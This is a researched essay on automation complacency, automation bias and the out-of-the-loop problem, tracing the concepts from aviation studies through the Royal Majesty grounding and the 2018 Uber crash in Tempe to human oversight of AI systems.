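# Automation complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem in human oversight of AI

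## The three terms and their origin in aviation

Automation complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem are three related problems people have when overseeing a machine that usually works. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means using the machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a machine are less able to notice that it has failed and take over from it. Researchers in aviation and industrial process control developed these ideas between the 1970s and the 1990s. They now apply to artificial intelligence because many AI products, and some laws, rely on a person to watch the system and correct it.

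All three terms apply to supervisory control, in which a machine does a task while a person watches it and steps in when needed. When air traffic control clears an airliner to climb to 10,000 feet, for example, a pilot enters that altitude into the autopilot, which flies the climb and levels off. The pilots check that they entered the right altitude, that the autopilot is in a mode that will stop there, and that the altimeter settles at 10,000 feet. It does on nearly every flight, but if the aircraft keeps climbing, a pilot has to notice within seconds, disconnect the autopilot and level off by hand.

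In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages of a task at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If there is a thunderstorm ahead, for example, weather radar gathers information about it. Software that predicts whether the storm will drift across the route does some of the analysis, a system that proposes a particular detour chooses an action, and an autopilot that flies the detour carries it out. The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine does. Pilots who have only radar still have to judge and decide, but if all four stages are automated, they only have to check.

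### "Complacency" in the incident files

Researchers took the word "complacency" from accident and incident reports. In April 1976 the US space agency NASA, by agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, opened a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and anyone else in aviation could report hazards they had seen. It received 1,464 reports in three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, identified automation as one of the less obvious problems in these reports, and thought that its potential for serious trouble "may not be fully understood". One report came from the air traffic control centre in Miami, where radar data processing had failed for five minutes. The warning for a frozen display failed too, and the controllers' screens went on showing an apparently normal picture.

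Later papers cite Billings and colleagues for the term, but the quarterly report does not contain it. The definition comes from the coding manual that the system's analysts used to classify incidents. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman quoted the manual's entry in 1993. It was one of several codes for behaviour, and it defined the term as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This code covers a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a judgement about whether the person had good reason to relax, and an analyst could hardly establish all three from a pilot's short account.

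In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, asked in the title of a conference paper whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. He complained that its definitions were vague, and he called for experiments. His own definition, as Singh and colleagues quote it, was "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", which does not specify what an experimenter should measure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, traces to the same paper the idea that experience, training and knowledge make crews complacent, even though they should prevent accidents.

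The term "complacency" remained vague. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, notes that it has been equated with overconfidence, contentment, self-satisfaction and loss of situation awareness, among other things. It also describes the criticism that complacency is a "folk model", a familiar word that seems to explain an accident but only replaces one label with another, so investigators can find it wherever they look. The experiments Wiener wanted were mostly done in the 1990s, and they shifted the meaning from a mood to something observable, how well a person checks. The definition at the start of this section follows that later usage.

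### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Meanwhile, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why overseers fail without referring to self-satisfaction. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including rare emergencies. The operator therefore watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, has to take over or call someone who can.

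Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice's output swings around the target. But these skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again. If he then takes control, he will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own correction, and fixing his mistakes adds to his workload. This happens when something is already wrong with the plant, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

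The operator also needs to understand the process. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is of limited use without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Afterwards, they remembered predictions and decisions they could use later, more than a list of readings. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has none of this knowledge, and if he must act quickly, he has to do so with very little information.

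Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check, step by step and in real time, a computer that decides faster and on more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, although the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not adequate. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

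She proposed modest remedies: operators should have some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and systems should shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

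The paper is a five-page argument with no experiment of its own. She calls it "humanly impossible" to monitor by eye for rare abnormalities, which is strong language given that vigilance studies measure a decline in how many signals people catch. Still, her argument doesn't depend on the operator being lazy or conceited, because a conscientious one would lose skill and current knowledge in the same way.

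### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter about how people use a machine's output to make decisions. They described two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, pilots might fail to act when the aircraft climbs past 10,000 feet because no warning sounds. A commission error is following wrong advice from a machine, such as accepting a detour from the route-planning software when the crew's own radar shows that it leads into a storm.

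The best-known study of the out-of-the-loop problem is Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's 1995 experiment on how people take over after an automated aid fails. They attributed the difficulty of taking over to loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the climb, a pilot perceives from the altimeter that the aircraft is at 9,800 feet and still rising fast, understands that the autopilot is in the wrong mode to level off, and anticipates that the aircraft will soon enter airspace where other traffic may be flying. A pilot can fail at any step. One who reads the altimeter correctly but forgets about the mode has perceived the situation without understanding it.

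Complacency is related to both of the other concepts. Endsley and Kiris counted it among the causes of lost situation awareness, which makes it a cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena and that attention is central to both.

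### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

An accident at sea shows how far the terms overlap. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. The next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in detail.

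According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver came apart about 52 minutes after departure, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed without accounting for drift from wind or current. It marked the change with a one-second series of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that flag, so it kept steering by the false positions.

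The autopilot did have a loud alarm of its own, set to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's separate dead-reckoning estimate. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed instrument, the two estimates agreed almost perfectly. The alarm never sounded, and for some 34 hours nobody noticed that the ship was drifting west.

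The officers' handling of the receiver fits the definition of complacency. They knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, yet they testified that they had not seen the letters during their watches, even though they took a position from that receiver every hour to plot on the chart. The plotting resembles Bainbridge's logbook. It looked like a manual check on the navigation system, but it reproduced the system's errors. The officers could have checked the position against Loran-C, a radio navigation receiver that did not depend on GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by that evening, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have led them to think a second source was unnecessary.

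Missing the letters was also an omission error. The autopilot's alarm had usually gone off when the GPS was unreliable, so the officers had come to wait for it, and this time it did not sound. The NTSB called this habit of treating a backup warning as the main indicator "primary/backup inversion", a phrase from Wiener and his colleague Renwick Curry.

Automation bias describes the officers' conduct that evening better than complacency does. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected, from the electronic map, to find the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, although the glare of the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer had the next watch. Shortly after 20:30 the lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket,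 and he acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the traffic lanes, but when the master asked about it at about 21:45 and again at about 22:00, he said he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the master left the bridge at about 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing. The lookouts were bringing him information, but he trusted the map over their reports. The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

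The out-of-the-loop problem is clearest in the last five minutes. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering without knowing why it had veered. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles off, went to the chart room to verify the position and ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. Both men could steer a ship, but they did not know where it was and had no time to work it out. An officer could be in that position without being complacent, for instance if he had just come on watch and was still checking the instruments.

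Some of what went wrong falls outside all three terms. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' "overreliance" on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the cues, poor training by the cruise line, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had written in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision too in that case.

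## Why people check a reliable machine too little

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of the kind Wiener had asked for. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple computer flight simulation. In the main one, they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, manage fuel and watch engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine also watched the gauges and dealt with malfunctions, but it missed some, which people had to catch themselves.

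For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for the rest it switched between the two every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and only 33% when it was constant, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The 33% includes people whose routine was constantly poor, so high reliability alone does not explain the effect, and constant reliability seems to be enough to cause it.

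When the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that people missed failures because other tasks competed with monitoring for their attention (multiple-task load). The result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display, because these sessions lasted 30 minutes and the routine failed often.

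Real machines fail much less often, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in which the routine failed only once. Most people noticed the failure if they had only the gauges to watch. Only about half of those doing all three tasks noticed it when it came in the first ten minutes, and fewer did when it came in the last ten. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS had seemed reliable for three and a half years, so even one failure in half an hour is frequent by comparison.

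### Following wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

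Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Missing an unannounced event was an omission error. Students without the aid made an average of 0.18 of these errors, and students with it made 2.44. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59% accuracy.) The aided students also made an average of 3.92 commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction even though the correct information was on the same screen.

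Still, the aided students did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. The aid's value would depend on how much worse it is to miss one of the rare events than an ordinary one. The students also knew the aid was imperfect. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. An automated alert falsely reported an engine fire, and every pilot shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indications of a fire. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

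The shutdown is hard to explain as caution alone, because a pilot who had knowingly acted on just the alert, to be safe, would have no reason to remember other signs of fire. Caution may still have played a part, since ignoring a real fire is worse than losing one of several engines. Skitka found some support for this in a set of written scenarios. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. The students knew how reliable each source was, and on average they did not favour the computer, but they did favour whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, especially if doing nothing could release radioactivity.

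Skitka concluded from the scenarios that people do not discount gauge readings they are shown, but follow wrong advice because they don't look for anything else. This would make automation bias very similar to complacency, but the consequences can differ. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people used a diagnostic aid for a simulated process plant. After they had got used to it being right every time, it gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. The missing diagnosis slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but the wrong one reduced accuracy much more. Presumably people notice when advice is missing and start working the problem out themselves, but have no such prompt when it is wrong. Researchers are still studying how the type of error matters, for example with a simulated drone collision-avoidance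 task in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026).

### The attention model and looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the two bodies of research in one model. The model starts with characteristics of the machine (such as its reliability, how constant that reliability is, and the degree of automation), the situation (mainly workload and competing tasks), and the person (such as fatigue and attitudes to technology). Together, these can shift the person's attention away from the information that would show whether the machine is right, and the person then loses situation awareness. This has no visible effect while the machine works, but when it fails, the person makes an omission or commission error.

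Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they become more likely to skip the next one. A failure with noticeable consequences makes them trust the machine less and check it more. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers could have been learning to skip checks for years, and they had no such failure to correct the habit until the ship ran aground.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested parts of this model on engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Students could verify the diagnosis by checking readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Clicking on a reading displayed it for ten seconds, so the experimenters knew which readings each student had opened.

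Late in the first experiment, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. On Skitka's account, those 18 would have skipped the readings that contradicted the aid. Seven did, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

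Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had opened the readings out of habit without taking in what they showed. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent no longer than when the aid was right. The timing alone doesn't confirm the suspicion, because noticing the contradiction could have caused the extra time.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed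 the aid anyway. These numbers are small, but the false reports resemble the pilots' memories of a fire. A log of which screens someone opened is therefore poor evidence that the person checked anything.

This second experiment only partly supported the first feedback loop. Students' trust in the aid rose as it kept giving correct diagnoses. But among students who had never seen it fail, six of the 22 who had seen five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with three of the 22 who had seen 20. If trouble-free experience makes people steadily more careless, the second group should have done worse. Perhaps most of the carelessness develops within the first few trials, or perhaps an afternoon is too short to show the effect. Trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. According to slides from a 2021 presentation at the US National Academies, people's stated trust in automation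 often correlates only weakly with how much they depend on it.

### Whether rare checking is a mistake

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures, which do not prove that someone checked too little. A person watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, and should look less often at one that rarely shows a problem. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will therefore miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that people look less often.

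A check is worth making if the probability of a failure, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking. As a simplified example, suppose that comparing the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS with Loran-C every hour takes $10 worth of an officer's attention (an invented figure), and that missing a GPS failure leads to a $7 million grounding. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of a failure in any given hour is more than 1 in 700,000. If a missed failure caused only a $7,000 delay, the threshold would be 1 in 700, and an officer whose receiver failed once in 10,000 hours should skip the check and do something more useful.

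So Moray and Inagaki are right that rare checking can be rational, but their argument is weakest where a failure would be catastrophic. The officer also has to know the failure rate to judge what a check is worth. Someone who had seen no failure in three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours, could not tell whether the receiver fails once in 50,000 hours, which would make each check worth $140, or once in a million, which would make it worth $7. The officer also makes the effort of checking, while the company and the passengers bear much of the loss from a failure.

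In the 1993 experiment, missing a gauge failure harmed nobody, and the tracking task needed constant attention. Neglecting the gauges may have been a sensible way to do well at the other two tasks. The detection rates can't confirm this or rule it out, because they don't measure how often people looked at the gauges.

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey tried to answer the objection in 2008, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation. They recorded which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. Manzey and colleagues later reported that 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and that those who did had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly.

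This answers half of the objection, because Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly. But their benchmark was full verification, which ignores the time and effort checking takes. Someone who opens nine of ten necessary readings falls short of that standard, but may still be making the best use of limited time. In the 2012 experiments, people checked less when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for simple faults, but completed 91.1% of the checks for the most complex ones, which also required trying out control actions. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues themselves described as an optimisation.

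Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) came closer to the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki wanted. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and calculated the best strategy. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others, which counts against the view that they were simply being rational. But they became more efficient with time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. On this evidence, people may start with a poor strategy and slowly improve it rather than relax as their trust grows.

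Looking at information without taking it in is also hard to defend as a sensible way to save effort, because the person does most of the work of checking and gets none of the benefit. At least some of the errors therefore seem to be real failures of attention. For the rest, nobody has shown that people check reliable machines less than they should, once the time and effort of checking are counted. But even if skipping each check is rational for the individual, an organisation that relies on that person to catch failures has a problem. Whether skipping the check was rational matters mainly for deciding whether to blame the person.

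### The "folk model" dispute

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized concepts such as complacency as "folk models". They argued that these concepts merely relabel a problem without breaking it down into measurable parts, that they are hard to falsify, and that people apply them far beyond the situations in which they have been studied.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these separately, that many experiments support them, and that they lead to different predictions and remedies. For example, taking away a task should help an overloaded operator, but an operator who trusts a machine too much needs better information about when it fails.

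The reply works for complacency as the experimenters use the term, because they made a prediction that could have turned out false. They predicted that people would miss more failures under a constant routine than a variable one. The 1993 results are also evidence against the everyday idea of complacency as self-satisfaction, which doesn't explain why the effect disappears when people have only the gauges to watch. But Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to any accident report that blames complacency without separate evidence of how the crew checked and what else they had to do. The NTSB had some evidence of this kind for the *Royal Majesty*.

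### What reduced the errors

Letting people experience a failure worked best. Half of the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, two of these 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the meantime, the students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings, 97.4% against 92.0% in the other group. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid went on working, but their checking did not decline. The experiment lasted only a few hours, so it did not test whether the benefit would last through months of faultless operation.

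The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

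In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. She also added the word "Verify" to every instruction that half of the students received. Neither the order nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if they mean that training cannot eliminate it, but some training does reduce it. They also concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, which they found in experts as well as beginners.

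The same experiment tested whether a second person helps. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "pilot" flew and a "co-pilot" helped to monitor. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. One reason may be that each person relied on the other, as people often do in groups. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which imitated a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The result therefore shows that adding a busy colleague doesn't help much. Skitka did not test a second person whose only task was to monitor. In the 1993 experiment, people with only that task caught nearly every failure.

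## Taking over from automation, and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Someone who notices that a machine has failed still has to do its task. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether having watched the machine makes the task harder to take over. Students chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task. Some worked alone, and the rest had an expert system that, depending on the group, recommended a route, acted if the student agreed, acted unless the student objected, or made every decision itself. Then the expert system broke down, and everyone had to choose without it.

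Students who had left everything to the system took longer to make their first decision than those who had worked alone. They knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. Students who had kept some role in the decisions lost less situation awareness. Navigation was the students' only task, so competing demands on their attention can't explain the delay. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information less actively when they watch than when they decide.

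In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which are +1 if more automation always goes with a better result and −1 if it always goes with a worse one. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for manual performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. More automation therefore tended to help while the machine worked and to hurt when it failed. The correlations measure how consistent these effects were but give little information about their size.

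The trade-off seemed steepest where machines went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six studies that crossed this threshold, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues recommended that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six studies, both by Manzey's group, measured performance after a failure, so the evidence for a general threshold is weak.

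In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the trade-off holds in complex real work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. In the one with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no significant difference to any of the measures. In their own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation did not change routine performance and improved situation awareness. These results are a good reason not to apply the averages to a control room. But of these studies of non-students, only the one with controllers measured manual performance after a failure, so there is also hardly any evidence that professionals take over well.

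### The last six seconds

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from vehicle data and cabin video.

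| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the SUV's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds her partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
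| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do this.

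### A design that relied on the operator

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required very abrupt braking, or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the SUV could manage on that road. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert them. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason.

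After the delay, the system braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact. The design therefore relied most on the operator in the worst emergencies. When the delay began, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and a rough calculation suggests that full braking from that point would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the SUV might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

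The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, in which the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

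About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She may have learned from such alerts to wait for one before acting, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* waited for their alarm. The alert just before the crash came far too late to help. Her failure to act until then was at least an omission error.

### The second operator and the cabin video

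Until autumn 2017, Uber had two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

A second operator might not have spotted Herzberg, since busy co-pilots did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. But a colleague in the next seat might well have discouraged Vasquez from using her phone, an effect Skitka did not test. The NTSB similarly described the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities.

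Cabin camera footage showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. On the first lap of the route, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same road where the crash later happened. Records show that her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed these videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

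### How the NTSB used the complacency research

The NTSB cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the 1993 experiment and its own investigation of the *Royal Majesty* to explain Vasquez's inattention. It concluded that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", and that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it.

The NTSB also cited Moray and Inagaki, but did not mention their objection that a missed failure doesn't prove someone checked too little. The objection is weak here because the cabin video recorded where Vasquez was looking. Her last look at the phone lasted five seconds, during which the SUV travelled about 100 metres. Nobody dividing their attention sensibly would look away for that long at that speed.

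The experiments also differ from the crash in another way. In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to monitor caught nearly every failure. Vasquez's job gave her little else to do, but she brought a second task with her. The participants couldn't do that, and they monitored for half an hour rather than months. Monitoring may therefore be harder for people left alone with a reliable machine than such experiments suggest.

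It is also uncertain how far automation caused Vasquez's behaviour. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and may have learned that looking away was usually harmless. But the show began streaming a few minutes before the SUV reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during the drive. Figures for her earlier trips could have shown whether she watched the road less as she gained experience, but the NTSB gave none.

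The agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, used the term more broadly in a concurring statement, blaming complacency for both Vasquez's phone use and Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Dekker and Hollnagel complained about this kind of stretching. Experiments on how people watch gauges don't show how managers decide on staffing.

### Misconduct or bad design

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

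Uber prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching video, so one objection is that streaming a show at the wheel is misconduct and that calling it complacency excuses it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. These facts make a strong case for holding Vasquez responsible, but Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it had good reason to expect that some would not be watching the road when they had to take over.

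Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, makes the opposite objection. He argues that the word "complacency" treats the fault as the operator's own when her circumstances produced it. In his view, the NTSB explained at length why people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, then inexplicably named the monitor as the probable cause. He suspects that safety agencies tend to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident. Green also reports Vasquez's claim that she was using the messaging app Slack for work, but he thinks this matters less than why she felt comfortable looking away.

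Green has a point about the NTSB's standard. The NTSB asked what an attentive driver could have done, but Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that even an attentive person who has been watching a machine may need longer. The lower end of the two-to-four-second estimate leaves little extra time. But Green goes too far in calling Vasquez's behaviour inevitable, because starting a television show is a choice, unlike the lapses of attention that everyone has during a dull task. He also argues that she could expect a timely request to take over, but Uber's procedures required operators to recognise hazards themselves.

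Vasquez missed Herzberg because of her own conduct, but Uber's design made her inattention enough to cause a death. Uber changed much of that design before it resumed testing in December 2018. It resolved the conflicts with Volvo's emergency braking and left that system on, and it stopped suppressing its own braking. It also put a second person back in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The braking changes matter most because they can protect a pedestrian even if nobody in the vehicle is watching.

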